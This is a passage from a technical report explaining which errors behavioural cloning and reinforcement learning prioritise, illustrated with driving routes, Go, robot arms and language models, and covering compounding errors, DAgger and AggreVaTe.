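# Which errors imitation learning and reward-based training prioritise

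## Policies, demonstrations and returns

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a system to make decisions. In imitation learning, the system copies the recorded decisions of a person or another system. In reinforcement learning, it tries decisions itself and receives a numerical score for the results. With limited data or capacity, it will make mistakes under either method, though not necessarily the same ones. Training adjusts the system to improve a single number, the objective, and other things being equal it removes the errors that worsen that number most. This report covers which errors those are under each method.

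### One short drive

A driver is going from home to a railway station. At the first junction, a left turn leads along a bypass to a park near the station in 6 minutes, and a right turn leads through the town centre to the same park in 12 minutes. The road splits again at the park, and going round it either way takes 4 minutes to reach the station.

A *situation*, s, which most papers call a "state", is everything the driver can take into account when choosing. Here that is which junction the car has reached. An *action*, a, is what the driver does there, left or right. A *policy*, written π(a|s), is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. An *episode* is one trip from start to finish, and the *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in it, which is 2 on this route.

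Each action produces a *reward*, a number that measures how good the immediate result was. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, uses a reward of −1 per step for route-finding until the traveller arrives. The example here uses −1 per minute. The *return* is the total reward over the episode: −10 by the bypass, −16 through town. Since a policy can involve chance, its quality is measured by the expected return J(π), which is the average return over episodes. A driver who turns left at the first junction three times in four has J(π) = 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × (−16) = −11.5.

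Two more quantities apply to single decisions. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and then following a given policy. At the first junction, Q is −10 for left and −16 for right. The *advantage* A(s,a) is Q(s,a) minus the policy's average return from that situation. The average at this junction is −11.5, so the advantage is +1.5 for left and −4.5 for right. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action.

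The *cost of an error* is the difference in action value between the right action and the wrong one. It is 6 minutes at the first junction and zero at the park. An action value depends on an assumption about how the rest of the trip is driven, so a wrong turn can delay a poor driver much more than a skilled driver who recovers from it.

### Two objectives

*Behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, starts from a record of someone else's trips. The person or system that made them is the *demonstrator* ("expert" in many papers), and the record consists of N pairs, each a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it. The learner's policy should make those actions probable:

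minimise (1/N) Σᵢ −ln π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

The Stanford CS 224R lecture slides *Imitation Learning* express the same formula as an expectation over the demonstrations. The term −ln π(a|s), called the *log-loss*, does not include reward. It is zero if the learner gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 1, about 0.29 at 0.75 and 4.6 at 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

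Reinforcement learning has a different target:

maximise J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H], over episodes that π itself produces

This setting has no demonstrator. Many texts multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, which keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode might never end. Murphy points out that the factor can be 1 when the horizon is fixed and known. The return is then the plain sum of rewards.

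Suppose the demonstrator turned left at both junctions on every trip, and the learner turns left at each with probability 0.75. The log-loss is 0.29 at both the first junction and the park. A wrong turn at the first junction adds 6 minutes, so errors there lower the learner's return by an average of 1.5 minutes a trip, while errors at the park don't affect it. If the learner had the capacity to fix only one junction, fixing either would reduce the log-loss equally, but only fixing the first would improve the return.

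The choice between imitation and reward-based training often depends on whether someone can supply demonstrations or a score. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, contrast Go and Atari games, which come with an unambiguous score, with tying a knot, which a person can show easily but can hardly score by formula. Some demonstrations come from things people already do, such as driving cars and writing messages. For a four-legged robot, collecting them may not be feasible, according to Stanford CS 224R. Where both demonstrations and a score exist, demonstrations still save a great deal of trial and error, and Osa and colleagues describe the usual compromise of starting from a copied policy and refining it by reinforcement learning.

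### Text as a sequence of actions

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Murphy explains how this fits the same framework. The situation is the user's prompt plus whatever the model has already written. The action is the next token, and the policy is the model, which outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Each action changes the situation only by adding that token to the end. The episode finishes when the model outputs an end-of-text marker, so the horizon is the length of the response.

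The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Taking logarithms turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, so the log-loss of a response is the sum of the log-losses of its tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.36 and a log-loss of 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.02.

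Training a language model by behavioural cloning, on prompts paired with example responses, is called *supervised fine-tuning*. Murphy counts pretraining as behavioural cloning too. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The demonstrators are therefore the people who wrote that text, few of whom intended it as a demonstration.

In the standard set-up for text, every token earns zero reward except the last, which earns a score for the whole response, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for an incorrect one. One can also treat the entire response as a single action with a horizon of 1, which is how Murphy presents the training of models that answer once and stop. Expected reward is the same either way, but the token-by-token view is more useful here because it lets one ask which token caused a bad answer.

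The fit is a little looser when a model searches the web or holds a conversation, because the next situation then includes what the tool or user sends back, which the model cannot know in advance.

### What log-loss measures

The *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If a demonstrator turns left nine times in ten at a junction and a learner turns left half the time, KL(demonstrator‖learner) is 0.368, while KL(learner‖demonstrator) is 0.511.

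Behavioural cloning minimises the first of these. Write π_dem for the demonstrator's policy, and consider the learner's expected log-loss in one situation, with the demonstrator choosing the actions. Adding and subtracting ln π_dem(a|s) inside the sum gives

Σₐ π_dem(a|s) [−ln π(a|s)] = Σₐ π_dem(a|s) [−ln π_dem(a|s)] + KL(π_dem‖π)

The first term on the right is the demonstrator's *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the demonstrator is. The learner cannot change this term, so training can lower the expected log-loss only by lowering the divergence, averaged over the situations the demonstrator visits. In the example, the expected log-loss is 0.693, of which 0.325 is entropy and 0.368 is divergence. A perfect copy would still have an expected log-loss of 0.325.

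Osa and colleagues reach the same result for whole trips. The probability of a trip is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and of what happens after each choice. Demonstrator and learner drive on the same roads, so the probabilities of what happens after each choice cancel in the ratio of their trip probabilities, leaving only the policies' choices. The divergence between the demonstrator's trips and the learner's is then the sum, over decisions, of the expected gap between ln π_dem(a|s) and ln π(a|s). A learner can reduce this divergence using only recorded trips, without a map or a clock.

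Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a KL divergence too, but with the learner as the first argument instead of the second. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the objective of most such training as expected reward minus β KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the model at the start of this stage and the constant β sets how strongly the penalty holds the learner π near it.

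### From road following to chatbots

Supervised copying of control decisions goes back at least to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964, but the best-known early case is *ALVINN*, in which Pomerleau (1988) trained a small neural network to turn camera and laser range-finder images into a direction of travel for a vehicle. The training images were simulated roads, so the network was not yet copying a person. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1990) reported that it could learn to steer a converted van from a human driver's example in under five minutes, and that it drove at up to 20 miles per hour.

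Policy-gradient methods change a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return. They took shape in the same decade, and Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992 is a common reference point. Later methods based on them, including GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), are now used to train language models. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) describes GRPO as sampling several answers to each prompt, then calculating each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards.

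Language models are usually trained first by imitation, through pretraining and then supervised fine-tuning, and then by reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as "usually applied in a sequential manner", but they found that a growing share of the application studies they surveyed from 2023 to 2025 mix the two.

### Three things that fix the priorities

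Which errors a training objective prioritises depends on the situations in which it counts errors, how heavily it penalises each one, and where that penalty comes from. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model that introduced GRPO, compares training methods using a similar scheme: the data source, the reward function and a "gradient coefficient", which scales how strongly each token changes the model's parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every token.

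Behavioural cloning counts errors in the situations the demonstrator reached, while J(π) counts them in the situations the learner reaches, which depend partly on its own actions. A driver who has copied only bypass trips and then strays into the town centre will meet junctions that no demonstration covered. Training on situations and actions that the learner produced is called *on-policy*. An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* comes close to isolating the effect of on-policy data. It used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers from a model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model on them as if they were demonstrations. One version sampled answers from the model as it stood before this training, and the other from the model as it changed. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the two versions did about equally well early on, but the second later did clearly better on both benchmarks.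 *DeepSeekMath* attributes this to the two sets of answers being nearly the same at first and differing more later.

Behavioural cloning penalises a learner according to how improbable it finds the demonstrator's action, regardless of what the alternative would have led to. Reinforcement learning penalises it according to the return lost. The difference matters most for a *misspecified* learner, which cannot represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and so must make some errors. *DeepSeekMath* compared on-policy rejection sampling, which reinforces every correct answer equally and ignores wrong ones, with GRPO, which can make wrong answers less likely and scales each update by the reward. GRPO did better, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of the penalty than it appears, because the GRPO runs also took their scores from a trained network, while the other runs used a fixed rule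 for checking answers.

In behavioural cloning, the demonstrator's choice is the only information about what counts as an error, and it does not show how bad the alternatives were. In reinforcement learning, somebody has to supply the reward. It may come from a clock, an answer key or a *reward model*, which is a network trained to predict human judgements. Reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). An error is then penalised by how much it lowers the predicted approval, which may not match the harm it does. Training largely treats the demonstrations or rewards as correct, but they can be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a set of judgements on mathematical reasoning made by well-trained annotators.

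## What behavioural cloning counts as an error

The log-loss of a recorded decision depends only on the probability the learner gave to the demonstrator's action, not on how it divided the remaining probability among the other actions.

Suppose a notice in the training text reads "The meeting begins on Tuesday". A language model gives "begins" a probability of 0.5 and "starts" the other 0.5. Two words later, it gives "Tuesday" 0.5 and "Thursday" 0.5. "Begins" and "Tuesday" each add −ln 0.5 = 0.69 to the log-loss, even though writing "starts" would leave the meaning of the notice unchanged and writing "Thursday" would make people two days late.

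A large body of text separates these two cases by how often writers use each word, not by how much harm a wrong word does. If half of all writers would put "starts" in that position, then 0.5 is the correct probability for a copy, and the loss of 0.69 is the entropy of the writers' own choices, which training cannot remove. If the earlier text makes clear that the meeting is on Tuesday, almost every writer would put "Tuesday", so the loss of 0.69 is nearly all divergence between the model and the writers, which training can reduce. The model also copies the writers' mistakes. If one notice in a hundred has the wrong day, a perfect copy will get the day wrong at the same rate.

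Log-loss does not distinguish between actions that no demonstrator ever took. Suppose the demonstrator always brakes at a red light and the learner does so with probability 0.99. The log-loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, whatever the learner does the other 1% of the time. If it brakes but also switches on the wipers, with a penalty of 0.1, the average penalty is 0.001 per light. If it drives through the light instead, with a penalty of 100, the average is 1, which is a thousand times higher for the same log-loss.

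Continuous actions such as steering angles need a slightly different measure. Osa and colleagues list log-loss as one of several losses for behavioural cloning, alongside squared error and absolute error. Squared error is a special case of log-loss. If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width σ centred on a predicted angle μ, then −ln π(a|s) for a demonstrated angle a equals (a − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. The loss then depends on how far the predicted angle is from the demonstrated one, not on what lies in the predicted direction. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives the example of a car merging into the left or right lane. The squared error can be the same for both, even if one lane is clear and the other has a car in it.

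### How strongly each record changes the learner

Training changes the learner by following the gradient of the log-loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each adjustable number changes. A network that chooses among a fixed set of actions first computes a score z for each one, known as a *logit*, and then converts the scores to probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Write a* for the action the demonstrator took. Its log-loss is

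−ln π(a*|s) = −z_a* + ln Σ_b exp(z_b)

The derivative of this loss with respect to the demonstrated action's logit, z_a*, is π(a*|s) − 1, and with respect to the logit of any other action b it is π(b|s). Gradient descent therefore raises the demonstrated action's logit in proportion to 1 − π(a*|s) and lowers each other action's logit in proportion to that action's current probability.

If the learner already gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.99, the upward push on that action's logit is 0.01. If the probability is 0.01, the push is 0.99, about a hundred times as strong, so confident errors change the learner most. The log-loss has no upper limit, but the push on a logit from a single record cannot exceed 1.

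The size of each downward push also doesn't depend on how harmful the error would be. Suppose the model gives "begins" a probability of 0.5, "starts" 0.4 and "ends" 0.1, and the text has "begins". The pushes are +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. Training pushes down "starts", a harmless synonym, four times as strongly as "ends", which would make the notice false, because the model gave "starts" a higher probability. Over many records of the same situation, the average push on each action is π_dem(a|s) − π(a|s), which reaches zero when the learner's probabilities match the demonstrator's frequencies.

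Behavioural cloning makes large corrections when the learner assigns low probability to a recorded action, which helps if the learner was wrong but not if the demonstrator made a mistake. Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021) tested this on an electric wheelchair in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*. The training data contained 82 runs of a driver steering round a rectangular course with a stop sign, including two in which the driver deliberately zigzagged or failed to stop. The policy trained with standard behavioural cloning did not learn to stop at the sign.

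Their remedy was to replace the logarithm in the loss with

ln_q(x) = (x^(1−q) − 1) / (1 − q)

which approaches the ordinary logarithm as q approaches 1. The effect is to multiply each record's gradient by π(a*|s)^(1−q). With q = 0.8, the value that worked best, a record with probability 0.9 keeps 98% of its influence and one with probability 0.01 keeps 40%. The wheelchair then learned to stop.

This works if, as Kobayashi and Enomoto assume, faulty records are few and the learner assigns them a lower probability than good ones. But correct responses to rare emergencies are often also few and improbable, so a rule based on probability alone will give them less weight along with the faulty records. When Kobayashi and Enomoto set q too low, the method discarded most of the data.

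### One unit per recorded decision

The factor 1/N in the behavioural cloning objective gives every recorded decision equal weight, whatever its consequences. Trips with more recorded decisions therefore count for more, and common situations dominate the total.

The number of decisions in a stretch of driving depends on how often the equipment records. At ten frames a second, a minute on a straight road produces 600 records and a two-second swerve round a cyclist produces 20. In text, if the average is over tokens, a 500-token answer has fifty times the weight of a ten-token one.

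Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, work out what this means for rare behaviours. Suppose behaviour i makes up a share ρᵢ of the records, and Dᵢ is the average KL divergence between demonstrator and learner on those records. The overall divergence is

L = Σᵢ ρᵢ Dᵢ

None of the terms can be negative, so Dᵢ can be no larger than L/ρᵢ. If training reduces L to 0.02, the divergence is at most 0.04 for a behaviour that makes up half the data and at most 2 for one that makes up 1%. A learner with a divergence of 2 gives the right action a probability of about one in seven. A low average divergence therefore guarantees very little about rare behaviours, although the learner may still do well on them.

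A driving network's overall accuracy can hide frequent errors on turns. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compares three existing networks that use dashboard video from real roads to predict whether a driver will accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. Overall accuracy was 78.0% for the weakest network and 83.3% for the strongest. The two were almost level on straight driving, at 90.0% and 90.4%, but on turns their accuracy fell to 32.4% and 50.7%.

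### Nine routine choices and a red light

A small example puts the probabilities and the costs together. A trip has nine routine choices, where an error costs 0.1, and one red light, where an error costs 100. The demonstrator always acts correctly, and an error at one point does not affect the others. Three policies have the following chances of acting correctly:

| Policy | Each routine choice | Red light | Log-loss per trip | Expected cost per trip |
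|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.196 | 10.0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Policy A has a log-loss of 9 × 0.01005 + 0.10536 = 0.196 and an expected cost of 9 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 100 = 10.0. Policy B's log-loss and error rate are both nearly five times A's, with about 0.9 errors per trip compared with 0.19. However, B's expected cost is about one-fiftieth of A's because it hardly ever errs at the light.

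Behavioural cloning ranks A above B and training on return ranks B above A, but both rank C first because it has the lowest log-loss and the lowest expected cost. The two objectives conflict only when the learner lacks the capacity or the data to be good at everything and so has to choose. If it can reach C, or get close, the choice of objective makes little difference.

### When better prediction gives worse results

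Go is convenient for testing this because it has large archives of human play and an undisputed score. The first AlphaGo learned to predict human moves before it trained with reinforcement learning, which Silver (2016) described as adjusting the policy towards winning instead of predictive accuracy. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

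"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" compares two networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves in amateur games from the KGS Go server. The other, AlphaGo Zero, began with random play and learned only from games against itself. On positions from professional games, the most probable move of the network trained on human games matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network, each after three days of training. A larger self-play network reached 51.3% after 40 days. When each network guided a program that searched ahead, the self-play program was beating the one trained on human games within its first 24 hours of training.

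The less accurate predictor of human moves was thus the better player. It is harder to say how much of this came from the way each kind of training penalises errors, because AlphaGo Zero also learned its moves with a log-loss and the two networks trained on different positions. AlphaGo Zero copied moves from its own search, which favoured those that seemed to lead to a win, so game results influenced which moves it copied.

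Each network also estimated who was winning, and the search relied on both these estimates and the suggested moves. In the paper's table, the self-play network had the lower error in predicting the winners of professional games, 0.177 against 0.207, although a sentence in the text states the opposite. If the table is correct, some of that network's playing strength may have come from better judgement of positions. The comparison shows convincingly that accuracy at predicting human moves is a poor measure of strength at Go, but it does not show why.

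Codevilla and colleagues measured how well prediction error forecasts driving success. They trained 45 networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, to copy the steering of an automated driver that had access to the full map and the position of every vehicle and pedestrian. They tested each network at several stages of training, with 25 trips per test. In a town that was not in the training data, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. This figure covers only the half of the tested models with the lowest error. Dropping the worst half tends to weaken a correlation, so the result applies mostly to choosing among reasonably good copies.

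Two of the networks had similar prediction errors. One completed most of its trips, and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Its steering error in a turn was large but brief, so it hardly affected the average error over thousands of frames.

Other ways of scoring the same predictions correlated better with success. Absolute error had a correlation of 0.61. Sorting the angles into left, straight and right and counting the mismatches gave 0.65. Codevilla and colleagues also gave errors more weight at higher speeds, on the reasonable assumption that a mistake matters more when the car is going fast, but found no improvement over plain absolute error.

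Adding test images from cameras pointing left and right produced the largest gain, raising the correlation for squared error to 0.77. Those cameras show roughly what a car sees once it has strayed from the demonstrator's path, so part of the original gap came from unfamiliar situations rather than from how each error was weighted.

Aich and colleagues repeated the 2018 study in 2025 with newer networks and harder routes. They tested 82 models on 36 CARLA routes that averaged 1.5 kilometres, and measured a driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The left-straight-right measure, the best in the 2018 study, had a correlation of only 0.22 with the driving score. Another 2018 measure, which counts a prediction as wrong if it is off by more than a set fraction of the correct angle, had a correlation of 0.56.

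They then gave more weight to errors in situations where the model was unsure, which raised the correlation to 0.69. They measured uncertainty by running each model several times with random parts of the network switched off and checking how much its predictions varied. They expected the weighting to help because driving datasets are almost entirely uneventful, so the dangerous moments tend to be unfamiliar to the model.

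I would not read too much into the exact figures. Many of the 82 models were versions of the same few designs, saved at different points in training or with parts disabled, so they are far from 82 independent tests. The new measure also combines several kinds of error in proportions that Aich and colleagues optimised, giving it an advantage over a fixed formula. On longer outdoor runs with a small remote-controlled car, plain error had a higher correlation with driving score than the weighted version. Still, both studies found that standard prediction error did not reliably indicate how well a model drives.

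### Rebalancing the demonstrations

One response is to change the weights. Suppose the light in the red-light example counts nine times, as much as the nine routine choices together. The log-loss becomes 1.04 for policy A and 0.96 for policy B, so behavioural cloning now selects B. A weight of nine is enough to reverse the order, even though the costs differ by a factor of 1,000.

Weighting each behaviour equally is still a guess about how much each one matters. If an error at the light had a penalty of 0.1 and a routine error had a penalty of 100, the same reweighting would choose B even though its expected penalty was ten times A's.

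Codevilla and colleagues sorted frames into eight groups by steering angle and drew equally from each group, which gave turns more weight. In the unfamiliar town, completed trips rose from 36% to 56%, while squared error barely changed, from 0.0065 to 0.0066. Each test had 25 trips, so completed trips rose from 9 to 14, which could partly be luck.

Parekh and colleagues ran a more careful test with a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm picked up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. In the other, it opened a drawer or moved a slider, depending on whether a light was on. They compared balanced data with data that underrepresented one behaviour, keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed. For the block task, the balanced dataset had 21 demonstrations of each position, while each unbalanced dataset had 9 of one position and 27 of each of the others. They trained ten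 policies on each dataset. Each of the five behaviours had a significantly lower success rate when it was underrepresented.

Cutting 21 demonstrations to 9 removes information as well as reducing the behaviour's weight in training. To separate the two effects, Parekh and colleagues repeated the scarce demonstrations until each behaviour had an equal share. They report no significant difference from the balanced data for four of the five behaviours, which suggests that weight accounted for much of the drop in performance. This result deserves some caution, because the plot's caption names the imbalanced policy as the comparison. The exception was the block on the right, where a switch often got in the arm's way and repeating the same few demonstrations did not teach the arm enough ways round it.

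Developers often make such adjustments by hand. According to Parekh and colleagues, the developers of the robot-control model OpenVLA greatly reduced the share of one large dataset, DROID, because this improved performance. Automatic methods instead try to infer the weights from the training loss. One such method, Remix, first trains a reference policy on the original data, then gives more weight to the behaviours where the new policy's loss is furthest above the reference policy's. With 10 slider demonstrations and 20 drawer demonstrations, Remix made the arm significantly better at moving the slider than balanced data did, but worse at opening the drawer.

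When a third of the demonstrations were poor, success with Remix fell for all five behaviours, significantly for four. In a similar test with the block, Remix raised the weight of the poor demonstrations from 33% to 53%. With the wheelchair, by contrast, Kobayashi and Enomoto improved the result by giving less weight to records with a high loss. A high loss can come from an important behaviour that the learner has not yet mastered, or from a bad demonstration that it should ignore, and the loss alone does not show which.

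Parekh and colleagues propose a refinement that estimates, for each group of demonstrations, the lowest loss the learner could reach if training concentrated on that group. Training then aims to bring the loss on every group to the same margin above its minimum. Poor demonstrations have a high minimum, so a high loss on them no longer gives them extra weight. In the block task, the method put 94% of the weight on the good demonstrations. The arm succeeded more often than with Remix, and the difference was significant for two of the three positions. In the drawer and slider task, the choice of method made no significant difference.

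Weights chosen by hand still did better than the learned ones. Parekh and colleagues explain the gap using the example of a robot that has to drop one ball into a large bin and throw another at a moving target. A small error in copying the throw makes the ball miss, while the same error in copying the drop does no harm. They would prefer to balance the behaviours' success rates instead of their losses, but measuring success requires running the robot and scoring the results, which can't be done with demonstrations alone.

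## How copying errors turn into lost return

An imperfect copy disagrees with the demonstrator now and then, and some of those disagreements lower its return. The *performance difference lemma* gives the exact total. Write π* for the demonstrator's policy, which here always chooses the same action in a given situation, and π̂ for the learner's. Let Q*(s,a) be the action value when the demonstrator makes every later decision. Then

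J(π*) − J(π̂) = Σₜ E[Q*(sₜ, π*(sₜ)) − Q*(sₜ, π̂(sₜ))]

The sum runs over the H decisions in an episode, and each sₜ is a situation the learner reaches. The bracketed term is zero when the two policies agree. When they differ, it is the return lost through the learner's choice, which is negative if the learner chose better than the demonstrator.

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, prove the lemma by considering episodes in which the learner makes the first t decisions and the demonstrator makes the rest. When t = 0 the expected return is J(π*), and when t = H it is J(π̂). Raising t by one gives a single decision to the learner instead of the demonstrator. The learner still makes every decision before it and the demonstrator every decision after it, so the change in expected return is the expected return lost through that one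 decision. Adding up the H changes gives the lemma.

For the learner that turned right at the first junction on a quarter of its drives to the station, the lemma gives the same loss as before, 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 minutes. The loss is larger if the town centre also has a junction where a wrong turn adds 8 minutes. The demonstrator would turn correctly there but always takes the bypass, so no record covers the junction and the learner has to guess. The learner reaches it on a quarter of its trips and guesses wrong on half of those, which adds 0.25 × 0.5 × 8 = 1 minute. The total loss rises to 2.5 minutes, but the log-loss on the recorded trips doesn't change.

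Behavioural cloning thus leaves out two parts of the sum: the learner's own situations and the cost of each error.

### Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guaranteed limit on a copy's losses grows quadratically with the length of the task. A short derivation uses the lemma with the two policies exchanged, so that the demonstrator makes the early decisions and the learner finishes:

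J(π*) − J(π̂) = Σₜ E[Q̂(sₜ, π*(sₜ)) − Q̂(sₜ, π̂(sₜ))]

The situations now come from the demonstrator, so the records cover them, but Q̂ is the learner's action value. The return lost to an error therefore depends on how well the learner acts afterwards, in situations it may never have been trained on.

Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the situations the demonstrator encounters. Over H steps, they disagree Hε times on average. Each disagreement can reduce the return by at most the reward still available, which is no more than H. The average total loss is therefore at most H × Hε = H²ε.

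How close a learner comes to that limit depends on what happens after an error. Take a learner with a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps. If each error costs one step and does no further harm, the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the first error ruins that step and every later one, step t is good only when the learner has made no error so far, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. The expected loss is then

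100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 37.2

Changing the error rate and the horizon shows the two patterns of growth:

| Chance of error per step | Steps | Loss if each error costs one step | Loss if the first error ruins the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 114 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss in the last column. At 1%, the loss only triples, because early errors ruin many episodes and leave little return to lose later.

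Tasks where a second error can undo the first fall in between. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training, the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the program's own last prediction. Their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 items for a program with a 1% error rate in training.

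The log-loss on the demonstrator's episodes is about 1.0 in all three of these 100-step cases, so they can't be told apart from the training figures. The quadratic limit is a worst case. Under some conditions, training on log-loss gives a limit that does not grow with the horizon, as the next section explains.

### DAgger: labels for the learner's own situations

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 remedies let the learner take over from the demonstrator gradually. One of them trained a separate policy for every time step, which is impractical for long tasks. Another, SMILe, produced a random mixture of policies, some worse than others. Ross and colleagues replaced them in 2011 with a simpler method, DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

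1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner trains on the record by behavioural cloning.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the demonstrator labels each situation it meets with the action the demonstrator would have taken there.
3. The new labels join all the earlier data, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds, after which the developer keeps the policy that did best in a separate test.

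In step 2 the learner steers the car, even when the demonstrator's label differs from the learner's choice. If the car strays into the town centre, the demonstrator's labels show how to get out. The same procedure works for text if a stronger model can take an answer that the learner has begun badly and supply the token the stronger model would have written next.

Early policies can be so poor that they spend most of an episode in situations a better policy would never reach. DAgger can therefore use the demonstrator's action instead of the learner's at some steps, with a probability that shrinks each round.

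Pooling the data also gives DAgger its guarantee. A training procedure has *no regret* if its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. When DAgger uses such a procedure, at least one of the policies it produces makes errors about as rarely in the situations that policy itself reaches as the best policy does in the pooled data.

The total loss also depends on how much return each error loses. The *recoverability constant*, often written μ, is the largest value of Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s,a) in any situation the learner may reach. It is the most return that one wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches, each term in the performance difference lemma is at most μ times the chance of an error, so the total loss is at most μHε.

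With μ = 3, H = 100 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 3. If one error can ruin a whole episode, μ is about 100 and the limit on the loss rises to 100, which is no better than for plain behavioural cloning. DAgger can teach a learner to recover only from mistakes that the demonstrator could recover from.

The ε in this formula is also measured over a wider range of situations than the ε in H²ε, which covers only the demonstrator's path. A learner of limited capacity may have a higher error rate over that wider range.

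Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game *Super Tux Kart*. A person demonstrated the driving, and a linear formula converted each 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering angle. The track floats in space, so a bad turn can send the kart over the edge. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. With behavioural cloning, extra demonstration laps did not improve the driving, because the laps were nearly alike and contained few recoveries. With SMILe, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

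This is good evidence that the choice of situations mattered, since the methods used similar amounts of data and the same kind of controller. But it comes from a single track, so it does not show how well the policy would drive elsewhere.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate future moves. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its play didn't show how to get past one when already pressed against it. The copy trained only on this play often got stuck there, and more demonstrations did not help. DAgger added the planner's labels for those positions. After 20 rounds of 5,000 records each, Mario travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250. Letting the planner take some of the actions in early rounds raised this to 3,030, probably because Mario spent less time stuck in one place. That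 was the best result from nine mixing schedules, so the small gain may be due to chance.

The benefit was smaller in a handwriting task, where a program read words one letter at a time. It recognised 82% of letters when it treated each one separately and 83.6% when it also learned from the correct previous letter. Training on its own previous guesses with DAgger raised this to 85.5%. Errors compounded less in this task because a wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input; the image of the next letter stayed the same.

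### AggreVaTe: a price for each error

DAgger still treats every disagreement with the demonstrator alike. In their 2014 paper, Ross and Bagnell describe a learner driving along the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the demonstrator's advice is to go straight, which is easy to copy. A policy that immediately drives off the cliff may therefore agree with the demonstrator more often than one that stays on the road.

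Suppose the trip has 100 steps. A wobbly but safe policy disagrees with the demonstrator at 5 of them and loses 0.1 of return each time. A second policy goes over the edge at the first step, losing 99, and agrees with the demonstrator from then on. The second policy is better by DAgger's measure, because its error rate is 1% and the first policy's is 5%. By the lemma, however, the second policy loses 99 in total and the first loses 0.5.

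AggreVaTe, short for "aggregate values to imitate", replaces the demonstrator's action label with the total cost that follows an action. The learner performs the task up to a randomly chosen step and tries some action, possibly a random one. The demonstrator then finishes the episode. The total cost from that action onwards is the *cost-to-go*, which is the demonstrator's action value with its sign reversed. The situation, the action and the cost-to-go are added to the pool of training data, and the learner trains on everything collected so far, as in DAgger.

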